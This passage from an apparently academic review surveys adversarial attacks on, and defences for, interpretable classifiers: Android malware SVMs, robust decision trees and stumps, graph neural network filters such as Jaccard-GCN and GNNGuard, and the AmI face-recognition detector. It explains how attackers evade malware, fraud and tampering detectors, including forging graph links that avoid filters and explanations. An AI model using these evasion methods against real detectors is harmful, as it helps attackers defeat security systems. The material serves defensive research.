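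Readability gives little protection, as an attack on a plain linear detector without a cap shows. Pintor and colleagues attacked a linear Android SVM by adding objects to malicious apps. Its robust accuracy was 0.58 with a budget of five added objects and 0.00 with 25. Their checks for failed attacks found no problems, as expected for a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. The set-up differed from that of the 2017 experiment, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

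Sec-SVM is also harder to interpret than the detector it replaced. Demontis and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and sparsity (the use of few features). A sparse model is easy to describe, but it is also easy to evade. Sec-SVM's cap on weights made Drebin more robust by giving thousands of features similar weights. A person can still look up any one of these features, but no short list explains a verdict.

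Evenly distributed weights also can't help once the attacker has changed enough features. In one of the 2017 attacks, the altered malware had feature vectors very close to those of benign apps. No classifier that sees only those features can separate the two groups well, whatever weights it uses. The remedy in that case is to choose features that are harder to change.

### When one edit changes many features

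The attack on real apps described in the third section evaded Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin. It inserts pieces of code from benign apps, and it succeeded with every malicious app that its software could process without an error. It had to add more features than it did against the ordinary SVM, as the 2017 results would suggest, but this gave little protection because of side-effect features.

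The two small detectors show why. Suppose inserting code for one useful feature also adds others. One piece of code then lowers the uneven detector's score by $3 + 0.5$, and another lowers it by $2 + 0.5$. Each piece inserted against the even detector adds three features and lowers its score by 3. With a margin of 4, the attacker now needs two insertions against either detector, so the even weights no longer have an advantage.

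In principle, the defender could sort insertions instead of features, but would need a list of every piece of code an attacker might insert and its effect on the score. Adding these effects together would also give the wrong total whenever two pieces shared a feature.

### Do even explanations predict robustness?

Some models have no weights to sort, so *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* tested whether the evenness of a model's explanations can predict its robustness instead. If it can, a designer could compare models without running thousands of attack steps on each app.

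The study used the Drebin dataset, with apps from 2010 to 2012, and the Tesseract dataset, which has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps from 2014 to 2016. It covered four linear classifiers (an ordinary SVM, Sec-SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression) and an SVM with an RBF kernel, whose boundary between malware and benign apps can be curved.

An explanation assigns each feature a relevance value $r_i$. Let $F(r,k)$ be the share of the total absolute relevance held by the $k$ most relevant features, out of $m$ features considered. (Here $m$ is a number of features, not a margin.) One of the study's two measures of evenness is

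$$\mathcal E_1(r) = \frac{2}{m-1}\Big[m - \sum_{k=1}^{m}F(r,k)\Big].$$

Evenness is 1 if all the features are equally relevant and 0 if only one is relevant. For relevance values of 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the cumulative shares are 0.50, 0.83, 0.92 and 1, and the evenness is 0.5.

The researchers attacked malicious apps by adding features and gave each app a robustness score, which is the average of $e^{-\ell}$ over different budgets, where $\ell$ is the model's loss after the attack. They measured how this score correlated with evenness. The table gives the correlations for integrated gradients, an explanation method that adds up gradients along a straight line from an empty feature vector to the app's own. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

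| Classifier | Drebin data | Tesseract data |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The correlation between the evenness of explanations and robustness is strong for some classifiers and weak for others. The study's text describes all the Tesseract correlations as significant at the 1% level, but its results table gives only $p < 0.1$ for the ridge classifier's correlation of 0.18. The correlation also depends strongly on the explanation method. With the plain gradient, it was −0.78 for the RBF classifier on Tesseract, so more even explanations went with less robustness. For the linear classifiers, no correlation can be computed with the plain gradient because it is the same for every app.

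Each figure in the table compares apps judged by the same classifier, and even a high correlation allows exceptions. For example, Sec-SVM's explanation for one malicious app had an evenness of 73%, and the attacker had to add at least 31 features. The explanation for another app was less even, at 63%, but the attacker had to add 39. One possible reason is that, in the formula for $k^*$, the number of changes depends on the margin as well as the weights. Integrated gradients also give zero relevance to every feature absent from an unaltered app. Those are the features this attacker adds, so evenness can reflect the weights under attack only indirectly.

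The study also found a significant relationship between average evenness and detection rates under attack for the better explanation methods. This result is suggestive, but the comparison covered only five types of classifier, one of which was built to have even weights.

A correlation also does not show that making explanations more even would make a model more robust. A non-linear model could have an even explanation at one point, yet its score could drop steeply after a few changes to the input. The study proposes a training penalty on uneven explanations as future work. Such a penalty would need its own adaptive test, because training might improve the measured evenness without making the model harder to fool.

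The measure is also unnecessary for four of the five classifiers, because sorting the weights of a linear model gives the exact answer with very little computation. It could be useful for models like the RBF classifier, which have no such shortcut. The correlation was also strongest for the RBF classifier.

### Thresholds in decision trees

A decision tree classifies an object by applying a series of tests, such as whether a transaction's amount, scaled from 0 to 1, is below 0.50. Each result leads to another test or to a final classification. A small tree is easy to read, but its classification can change abruptly at a threshold. Raising the amount from 0.499 to 0.501 may change the classification from "legitimate" to "fraud". In a linear model, the same increase would change the score by only 0.002 times the feature's weight.

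Ordinary training makes this worse because it picks the threshold that best separates the training examples, regardless of how close they are to it. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ten points that a tree could split on either of two features. The first split classifies eight points correctly, but they all lie so close to the threshold that an attacker could cause all ten to be misclassified by moving them slightly. The second split classifies only seven correctly, but an attacker who can move the points no further than before cannot reduce that number.

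Their method, robust splitting, looks for the second kind of split. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$. For every candidate threshold $\eta$, the examples between $\eta - \epsilon$ and $\eta + \epsilon$ could end up on either side. The method rates the split by its quality under the worst arrangement of these examples, and then picks the feature and threshold with the best worst-case rating:

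$$j^*, \eta^* = \arg\max_{j,\eta}\ \min_{\text{allowed changes}} S(j,\eta),$$

where $S$ is the usual measure of how good a split on feature $j$ is.

Consider a decision-tree node with ten fraudulent and ten legitimate transactions. One threshold sends eight frauds and two legitimate transactions to the left. Its information gain, the amount by which the split reduces uncertainty about the class, is 0.28 bits. But if three of the frauds on the left and three of the legitimate transactions on the right lie within $\epsilon$ of the threshold, allowed changes can move all six across it. Each side then has five of each class, and the gain is zero. A second threshold sends seven frauds and three legitimate transactions to the left, with no examples nearby. Its gain is only 0.12 bits, but no allowed change can reduce it. Ordinary training picks the first threshold, while robust splitting picks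 the second because its worst-case gain is higher.

With $n$ examples near the threshold there are $2^n$ arrangements, too many to check. For single trees, Chen and colleagues instead look for the arrangement that makes the shares of the two classes on the left as equal as possible, as in the example. For boosted trees, which add up the scores of many trees, they check four cases: leave the examples alone, move them all left, move them all right, or swap the two sides. This is a rough approximation, so the training does not guarantee a robust model.

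Their evaluation was more exact because, on smaller models with two classes, they used an older attack that solves an integer optimisation problem to find the smallest change that causes an error. The table gives the average of these smallest changes, counting only test examples that the model classified correctly before the attack. The size of a change is the largest change to any one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

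| Dataset and model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Smallest change, ordinary | Smallest change, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, one tree | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Diabetes, one tree | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Ionosphere, one tree | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| cod-rna, 80 trees | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1, 60 trees | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
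| Handwritten 2s and 6s, 1,000 trees | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

Robust splitting helped in every case, but the gain varied widely, and on cod-rna it was small while accuracy fell by more than eight points. The three datasets with single trees have only 70 to 154 test examples each, so their accuracy figures are rough.

The exact attack also showed that a weaker attack can greatly overestimate the change needed to fool a model. For the ordinary model of handwritten digits, a general-purpose attack that only queried the model found an average change of 0.168, more than two and a half times the true minimum of 0.064. Chen and colleagues had only the weaker attack for the larger datasets, so the changes reported there may be well above the true minimum.

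They also criticise an earlier attempt to apply adversarial training to boosted trees, which made the model more robust to attackers who change a few features but less robust to small changes spread over many. They suggest the order of training may be the cause. Each new tree is trained on attacks against the trees before it, but the first few trees never change and may remain the ensemble's weak point.

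Most of the large gains on bigger datasets came from ensembles of hundreds of trees. A person can read each tree but can't follow how 200 of them combine to produce a prediction, so these results provide little evidence about models that are interpretable in practice.

### Exact worst cases for stumps

A decision stump is a decision tree with a single question. One stump is usually too simple to be useful, but boosting can build an accurate classifier by adding many stumps one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) shows that the worst case for such a classifier under attack is easy to compute exactly.

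Each stump looks at one feature, so the total score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. If the attacker can change every feature by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the lowest possible score is the sum of the lowest contributions:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} F(x+\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\ \min_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon} F_k(x_k+\delta_k).$$

Here $F_k$ is the sum of the stumps that use feature $k$. It changes only at their thresholds, so the defender has to check only one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds within the attacker's reach. With $T$ stumps, the calculation takes time proportional to $T \log T$, mostly for sorting the thresholds.

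Suppose a positive score means fraud, and a fraudulent transaction has these contributions.

| Feature | Value | Contribution | Lowest within ±0.1 | Lowest at any value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.50 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Age of account | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Number of recent payments | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

If every feature can change by up to 0.1, the score can't fall below 0.2, so the verdict can't change. The third feature has no threshold within 0.1 of its value, so changing it by that much doesn't affect the score.

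The sorting method from the start of this section also works here, for an attacker who can change a few features by any amount. The score can fall by up to 0.9 from changing the amount, 0.4 from the age and 0.7 from the payments. The largest two add up to 1.6, which exceeds 1.5, so two changes are enough. A stump on a yes/no feature is just a weight, so the linear detector is a special case of this kind of model.

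Andriushchenko and Hein can compute the worst case exactly, so they choose each new stump to minimise the loss under the best possible attack. For a given threshold this is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Adversarial training of a neural network, by contrast, relies on whatever attack the defender runs.

Larger trees lose this property because a question about one feature can determine which question comes next. Finding the exact worst case for an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so Andriushchenko and Hein compute a bound instead. They find the worst outcome for each tree separately and add these up, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose two trees each contribute 0.5 to a score. The first drops to −0.2 if the amount rises, and the second drops to −0.2 if it falls. The amount can't do both, so the true worst case is 0.3 and the verdict is safe. But the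 bound is −0.4, so the method can't prove that.

The bound was still useful for training. On images of handwritten digits, boosted trees trained this way had a robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) of 12.5% when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 23.2% on images of clothing with a limit of 0.1, and 74.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a limit of 8/255. Andriushchenko and Hein describe these rates as competitive with those of provably robust neural networks at the time. Even so, only about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 photographs were classified correctly in the worst case.

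The method is designed for continuous features and small changes to all of them, so such a certificate would cover few realistic attacks on loan or app classifiers.

### Readable concepts from an unreadable network

A concept bottleneck model is designed to combine the accuracy of a neural network with a readable decision. The network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "sends paid text messages" or "hides its icon". A simple model, often a linear one, then classifies the object from these concepts alone.

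The methods above apply only to the second stage. Suppose the network finds four suspicious concepts in an app, each with a weight of 1, and the constant is −2. The score is 2, and sorting the weights shows that the attacker must remove three concepts. But a single edit to the app might cause the network to miss all three. The certificate therefore gives the number of concepts the attacker must remove, although the attacker's budget is measured in edits. The same mismatch weakened Sec-SVM, and here edits affect concepts through a neural network whose worst case is hard to compute.

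An adaptive attack on such a model should therefore follow gradients through both stages, from the final verdict back to the original input. A test that only flips concepts would not measure how easily the network that produces them can be fooled. The same applies to networks that explain a verdict by comparing the input with stored examples, if another neural network computes the similarity.

Defenders can check the named concepts. If the network predicts that an app doesn't send text messages, an analyst can look at the app's code. An attacker would then have to fool both the network and the analyst, but only in the cases that someone checks.

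### Finding a weakness and fixing it

The 2017 experiments on Drebin count against the argument that interpretable models resist meaningless changes because they rely on features that make sense to people. The ordinary SVM was easy to fool, even though every weight could be inspected. A declaration that the app uses a touchscreen was among the features that the attack most often added to evade it. This declaration reveals almost nothing about what an app does, but few malicious apps in the data included it, so training led the SVM to count it as a sign that an app was benign.

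But anyone who looked through the weights could have found that problem before an attacker did, and could have removed the feature or limited its weight. A neural network may rely on the same accident of the data without any single number that reveals it. The better argument for interpretability is therefore that it makes weaknesses easier to find, measure and repair. This is clearest for linear models and stumps. Each feature contributes separately, so both a person reading the model and an algorithm computing the worst case can consider it on its own.

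This advantage disappears as models become more complicated. A single deep tree is still readable but has interactions between features, and an ensemble of 1,000 trees is neither readable nor easy to certify exactly. The repairs also have drawbacks. Sec-SVM's explanations were longer and its detection slightly worse, and robust splitting sometimes reduced accuracy by several points. Publishing a rule also gives attackers the weights they need to rank features, a risk that a later section covers.

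None of these experiments isolates the effect of interpretability. Demontis and colleagues compared only linear detectors, and Chen and colleagues compared only trees, so in both cases the gain came from changing how the model was trained. Andriushchenko and Hein compared different types of model, but their boosted trees were only competitive with the neural networks and were too large to read. A later section describes a 2025 Android malware competition that included Sec-SVM and offers a more direct comparison with adversarial training.

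## Do defences that detect tampering through explanations or similarity hold?

Most of these defences work well against the attacks their designers studied, but much less well against an attacker who knows how the defence works. The designers look at how known attacks change the data, write a simple rule that separates altered data from ordinary data, and filter out or reject anything that breaks the rule. For example, if forged links usually connect nodes that have nothing in common, the defender can delete every such link. Only the test for tampering has to make sense to a person, so the classifier itself may be an ordinary neural network that nobody can interpret.

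### How Jaccard-GCN came about

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined the changes that Nettack and three other attacks made to citation graphs. The attacks mostly added links, which tended to connect the target to papers with different words and a different topic. In one case, Nettack attacked a paper with three links by removing a link to a similar paper and adding links to two papers that shared no words with the target. It didn't edit any words, although it could have.

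The researchers first let a GCN learn a weight for each link during training. On one attacked paper, an ordinary GCN chose the wrong topic with 99.8% confidence, while the GCN with learned weights chose the right one with 91.2% confidence. Most links between dissimilar papers had received low weights, and the attack had added every link between the target and a paper that shared no words with it. This suggested deleting such links before training, a defence that takes less computation.

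The rule uses the Jaccard similarity of two nodes $u$ and $v$ with yes/no features:

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}.$$

$M_{11}$ is the number of features that both nodes have, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the features that only one of them has. Jaccard-GCN deletes every link whose score is at or below a threshold, then trains a GCN on the remaining graph. For example, a node with features {a, b, c} and a node with features {d, e, f} have a score of 0, so the filter deletes any link between them. If an attacker adds feature a to the second node, the two nodes share one feature out of six. The score rises to 1/6, or about 0.17, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 keeps the link.

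Wu and colleagues set the threshold at zero and attacked 40 papers in each of two graphs. The table shows the percentage of these papers that the GCN still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora-ML, no filter | Cora-ML, filter | Citeseer, no filter | Citeseer, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| JSMA | 0 | 77.5 | 5 | 77.5 |
| Nettack | 2.5 | 60 | 2.5 | 77.5 |
| IG-JSMA | 0 | 75 | 2.5 | 80 |

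The filter changed accuracy on the clean graphs by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The experiment doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' claim that the defence is independent of the attack, because none of the four attacks was designed to evade the filter. Their similar results show only that they all tended to add the kind of link it deletes.

One of the four attacks, IG-JSMA, was the researchers' own. It chose its changes by ranking links and features with integrated gradients, the explanation method described for malware in the previous section. In a separate test on 100 random targets per graph, it left at most 1% correctly classified, while the version with ordinary gradients left 4% to 6%.

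### Choosing links that pass the filter

The attacker in the example above edits features to get past Jaccard-GCN, but an attacker can also do so by searching only among the links that the filter would keep, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did (see the fourth section). Their gradient attacks didn't need adapting. A link that the filter deletes has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero and the attack doesn't choose it.

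The new forged links connected papers on different topics about as often as in attacks on an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues take this as a sign that Jaccard similarity is poorly suited to finding links between classes. A forged link does harm by giving a paper a neighbour in the wrong class, and papers on different topics can easily share a few words.

Raising the threshold helps only up to a point. Suppose two papers each contain 20 of the listed words. If they share one, their score is $1/39$, or about 0.03, which is enough to pass a threshold of zero. To pass a threshold of 0.1, they need to share four, for a score of $4/36$, or about 0.11. But a slightly higher threshold would also have deleted the genuine link that Nettack removed in the 2019 example, which scored 0.113 even though Wu and colleagues call the two papers similar.

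An attacker can avoid the filter without seeing the defended model. In *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Zhan and Pei (2021) designed an attack that never adds links below a chosen Jaccard score, because a defender could easily remove them. The attacker knows the graph and the features but has no labels, model parameters or training data. Instead, the attacker clusters the nodes and trains a surrogate model using the clusters as class labels.

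The same paper describes another defence that works only until the attacker learns of it. Mettack is a poisoning attack that computes gradients through the training run, and Zhan and Pei noticed that it made most of its changes close to the labelled training nodes. They therefore trained the GCN on the validation nodes instead. With 20% of Cora's links changed, this raised accuracy from 55.9% to 80.5%. But an attacker can remove the pattern by spreading the changes more evenly. Zhan and Pei's own attack does this by dividing the nodes into several groups, calculating gradients for each, and skipping changes whose estimated effect varies too much between groups.

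Injected nodes are also difficult for the filter, because the attacker chooses all their features and can make them resemble the nodes they link to. In *GANI* (2022), an injection attack lowered the accuracy of Jaccard-GCN on Cora from 83.6% to 78.4%, while Nettack lowered it only to 81.8%. The loss is modest, but it shows that a defence that resists Nettack may be less resistant to another type of attack.

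The problem also appears on large graphs with continuous features. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a version of the filter for continuous features and tested it on a graph of about 169,000 papers. It gave some protection against a non-adaptive attack, but did slightly worse than an undefended GCN under an adaptive one. They used only one random seed, so this small difference may be noise.

### GNNGuard's weights

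GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, introduced, applies the same idea inside the network. In each layer, it compares the current representations $h_u$ and $h_v$ of two linked nodes by their cosine similarity, $s_{uv}$, and gives more weight to similar neighbours:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u^\top h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}, \qquad \alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_w s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{n_u}{n_u+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n_u+1}.$$

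The sum covers all of $u$'s neighbours, and $n_u$ is the number of them with non-zero similarity. GNNGuard then sets the weights of the most suspicious links to zero. Finally, it mixes each layer's weights with the previous layer's, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly during training.

Suppose a node has two genuine neighbours and one forged neighbour. With equal weights, the node and its neighbours would each count for 0.25. The table shows the weights GNNGuard assigns, before any pruning, when the forged neighbour is unlike the node and when it is similar.

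| Node | Similarity | Weight | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | – | 0.250 | – | 0.250 |
| First genuine neighbour | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.6 | 0.300 |
| Second genuine neighbour | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.3 | 0.150 |
| Forged neighbour | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.6 | 0.300 |

The defence cuts the influence of the dissimilar forgery by 70%. But it gives the similar forgery more influence than equal weighting would, which reduces the influence of a genuine neighbour.

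Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard on graphs poisoned by Nettack, which attacked 40 target nodes. For each target, Nettack could change as many links as the node had. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly after the attack.

| Graph | No defence | Jaccard filter | SVD-GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
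| ogbn-arxiv (papers) | 23.5 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| Disease pathways (proteins) | 21.5 | 34.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |

The GNNGuard paper reports an average improvement of 15.3% over earlier defences across five types of GNN. With the GCN, the gains were much smaller on two graphs with continuous features. All the attacks were standard versions of Nettack and Mettack, which are not adapted to evade GNNGuard. In the paper's case study, Nettack added four citations between a paper on internet technology and very dissimilar papers on artificial intelligence, the pattern GNNGuard is designed to catch.

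To attack GNNGuard, Mujkanovic and colleagues only had to move its filter, as the fourth section noted, and enlarge a small constant to keep the calculation stable. The strongest attacks then connected nodes with very similar features and deleted links more often than attacks on most other defences, although most changes were still additions. A defence that only reweights existing links can't restore a link to a genuine neighbour once the attacker has deleted it.

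Attacks on GNNGuard forged links between nodes of the same class more often than attacks on a GCN did, which suggests that GNNGuard blocked some of the harmful links. But only two defences in that study kept some advantage over a well-tuned GCN, and GNNGuard was not one of them. The test followed GNNGuard's released code, which differs from the paper and has the learned part of the pruning switched off. The version in the paper might do somewhat better, since removing pruning in Zhang and Zitnik's own experiments lowered a GCN's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv from 42.5% to 35.0%.

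GNNGuard's poor results against rewritten text (see the second section) fit the same pattern. An attacker who rewrites a node's text also changes the similarities the defence relies on.

Zhang and Zitnik also adapted GNNGuard to graphs in which linked nodes needn't have similar features. This version compares the patterns of links around each node instead. On artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, it raised a GCN's accuracy under attack from 38.5% to 71.5%. An attacker can't change these similarities by editing node features, but every forged link changes the pattern around both nodes it joins. An adaptive attacker could look for links that do damage and make the two nodes look more alike.

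### Forged links that stay out of the explanation

An analyst can also look for forged links by asking why the model classified a particular node as it did. GNNExplainer, an algorithm from 2019, finds a small set of links and features that account for a prediction. For links, it gives each one near the node a value $m_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the link by that value, and solves roughly

$$\min_m \ -\log p_\theta\big(\hat y \mid A \circ m,\, X\big) + \gamma \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}.$$

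Here $\hat y$ is the class the model predicted. The first term preserves the prediction, and the second keeps the explanation small. The links with the highest values form the explanation. If one forged link changed the prediction, it should be among them, because the prediction depends on it.

*Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021) found that GNNExplainer could help an inspector find forged links, then introduced an attack that avoids this. The attack, GEAttack, knows about the explainer and adds a penalty for any forged link that the explanation would show. For a target $v$ and a wanted class $t$, its objective is roughly

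$$\min_{A'} \ \ell\big(f_\theta(A', X)_v,\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_{(v,j)\ \text{forged}} m_{vj}(A').$$

This attack uses the penalty method from the fourth section, with the explanation as the detector. A separate optimisation produces the values $m$, so the attack computes gradients through that optimisation's steps, much as a poisoning attack computes gradients through training. It reportedly worked against GNNExplainer and a second explainer.

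Suppose an analyst reads the five most important links in each explanation. One forged link would give the wrong class a probability of 0.95 and rank first in the explanation. Another would give it a probability of 0.60 and rank eighth. With two classes, either link changes the prediction, so the attacker chooses the second, which the analyst would not see.

The attacker wants to change a prediction and hide the forged link, but these aims conflict because a link that changes a prediction is usually important to that prediction. The attack depends on the analyst reading only part of the list of links. If a target has four links and the analyst checks them all, the analyst will see the forged one but still has to recognise it as forged.

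The same approach works on images, where an explanation is often a map of the most important pixels. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2020) describes attacks that optimise for a chosen class and a chosen map at the same time. These attacks succeeded against four main types of explanation method. The researchers suggest that this is possible because a classifier and its explainer are often poorly matched, which lets an attacker fool both. A normal-looking map is therefore weak evidence that nobody has altered the image.

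X-Ensemble, a defence from *Interpretability Is a Kind of Safety* (2020), tries to make detection harder to evade by using several types of explanation. It trains a separate detector on each type and combines their results with a random forest. An attacker would have to make several explanation maps look normal at once, and the forest provides no gradient to guide the attack.

The first obstacle could be real, since each additional explanation restricts the attacker further. But the missing gradient offers little protection by itself, because an attacker can search using only the model's scores, as the genetic attack on random forests in the third section did.

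### Two networks that have to agree

AmI, introduced in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018), is designed to detect photos altered to fool face-recognition systems. It is based on the idea that a network should identify an unaltered face by features that people recognise, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An altered photo looks almost the same to a person, so the network probably misidentifies it because of something other than those features.

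The method first searches for the neurons that correspond to each facial feature. To find those for the nose, it replaces the nose in one photo with other people's noses and records which neurons change more than the median for their layer. It then copies the original nose onto other faces and records which neurons change no more than the median. Neurons that meet both conditions are called witnesses.

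AmI then makes a copy of the network that amplifies the witnesses and dampens other strongly active neurons. If the two networks identify the person in a photo differently, AmI rejects the photo. The original tests used seven kinds of attack, none of which targeted the detector. AmI detected 94% of altered photos, averaged over the seven kinds, and wrongly rejected 9.91% of unaltered ones.

In the abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) answers the title's question with one word, "No." He picked a wrong identity at random and altered each photo until the original network chose that identity with high confidence. He then checked whether the second network happened to agree. If it didn't, he tried again with another identity. This worked for every photo, after a median of 25 attempts, without changing any pixel by more than 0.01.

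The two results are more compatible than they look. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts to succeed implies a chance of about 2.7% per attempt. AmI would then catch about 97% of individual attempts, close to the detection rates in the original tests, but still fail against an attacker who can keep trying.

Carlini calls his attack oblivious to the defence because it uses only the original network to alter the photo. But it uses the detector to decide when to stop, so the attacker needs either a copy of AmI or permission to submit many photos. Any wrong identity counts as success, so the experiment doesn't show how well AmI would do against someone trying to impersonate a particular person, who has fewer options. Carlini expects an attack designed for AmI to need far fewer attempts.

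### A setting for every attack

Ma and Ye (2025, *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*) tried to reproduce AmI's results and found that the results depended heavily on $\beta$, a setting that controls how strongly AmI amplifies the witnesses. The original paper gives a value of 60. The table shows the percentage of altered photos that AmI detected. The first two attacks, which paste a patch or a pair of glasses onto the photo, each have two figures, one for each way of choosing the false identity.

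| Attack | Original paper | Retest with $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ needed to match the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97, 98 | 19, 40 | 8, 8 |
| Glasses | 85, 85 | 36, 44 | 19, 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91 | 66 | 12 |
| BIM | 90 | 61 | 14 |

A defender can't use the last column without knowing which attack will be used. Ma and Ye also found that results varied with the operating system and software library, though they tested only a few photos per set-up.

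Ma and Ye then tested AmI on photos altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. With $\beta = 5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 photos that the original network had misclassified. But it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the network had classified correctly, which they count as false alarms. They give no figure for unaltered photos at this setting, but AmI's second network disagrees with the original so often that AmI would probably flag most of those too.

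This test doesn't overturn Carlini's result either, because the photos were fixed in advance and no attacker could try again after seeing the new detector's response.

### When a filter can still help

All these filters require the attacker to keep the altered input from looking too suspicious. If the classifier stays the same, this constraint can't help the attacker, but it hurts the attacker only to the extent that it removes harmful options. Suppose 50 of 1,000 possible links would each change how a target is classified, and the filter blocks 45 of them. An old attack that always chooses one of the 45 fails every time, which makes the defence look perfect, but an attacker who knows the filter can still succeed with one of the other five.

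A filter protects a target if it blocks every harmful change or forces the attacker to make many more changes for the same effect. A defender can measure this by running the same adaptive search with and without the filter and comparing how many changes the attack needs. If a typical target takes two forged links without the filter and six with it, the filter has made the attack harder but hasn't prevented it. The comparison should also count the genuine links that the filter deletes, since these may have been helping the classifier.

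A similarity filter also protects better when the features it compares are hard to forge. Comparing self-written profiles gives little protection, because a fraudster can copy the profile of the account they want to link to. Comparing several years of verified payments would be more useful, because a new account would have no such history and a stolen one would have somebody else's. The fraudster could still look for an existing account with a suitable history, but might find only a few and be unable to take over any.

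Detectors can also deter attackers by letting the defender penalise failed attempts. If a bank closes an account after each rejected photo, an attacker who needs 25 attempts loses 24 accounts. An attacker with a copy of the detector can avoid these losses by testing photos privately and submitting only the one that passes.

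## What do adversarial training and certificates achieve on graphs?

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights by training it on inputs that an attack has altered, whereas the filters and detectors in the previous section mostly leave the weights alone. On graphs, it can give large gains against forged links, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the type of GNN. There is much less evidence on whether it helps against changed features. Certificates exist for changes to links and to features, but they cover only small attack budgets or small neighbourhoods.

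### One step of adversarial training

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{\tilde G \in \mathcal B(G)} \ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big),$$

where $G$ is the clean training graph, $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs within the attacker's budget of it, and $m$ is the number of labelled nodes. The inner problem is the attacker's search for the worst graph, and the outer problem is the defender's search for weights that do well even on that graph. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between the two.

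A training step begins with an attack on the current model. Like PGD on graphs in the fourth section, it follows gradients to raise the probabilities of the most harmful link changes. If these overshoot the budget, the attack projects them back to the nearest permitted ones. For example, if three possible changes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 but the budget is one change, the projection subtracts a third from each, leaving 0.57, 0.37 and 0.07. After 20 rounds of this, the attack samples an actual graph $\tilde G$ from the probabilities. The defender then makes one ordinary update of the weights, with $\tilde G$ in place of $G$:

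$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big).$$

The next step starts again from the clean graph and attacks the model with its new weights. Gosch and colleagues train for up to 3,000 passes and leave out the attack for the first ten to stabilise training.

This procedure is designed for evasion and doesn't carry over to poisoning. It needs the clean graph as its starting point, but after a poisoning attack the defender has only the altered one. If a node has three genuine links and two forged ones, an attack during training with a budget of two could restore the original by deleting the forgeries, but it is more likely to add two more, because deleting them would probably lower the loss. Adversarial training also prepares the weights for an attacker who acts after training, whereas a poisoner changes the graph beforehand to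 make the training itself go wrong.

### Robustness from memory

Gosch and colleagues show that perfect robustness to evasion is trivial to achieve when the test nodes are already in the training graph, as on Cora. The defender stores the clean graph and classifies from that copy whenever an altered graph arrives. The predictions never change, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy, even though the model itself has not learned to resist attacks. This also works against altered features, since the stored copy includes the original features.

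Real models don't store the graph as explicitly, but self-training can have a similar effect. In self-training, a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, and a second model also trains on these predictions. Earlier studies often combined this with adversarial training. Because the first model uses the clean graph and the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, the second model learns the clean predictions for the test nodes. When Gosch and colleagues separated the two techniques for a GCN on Cora, most of the robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training alone could even make the model less robust.

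They then trained a more flexible GNN against an attacker who could make as many changes as Cora has links. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% after a PGD attack of the same size. It had learned to ignore the links and had memorized the guessed label that went with each node's features.

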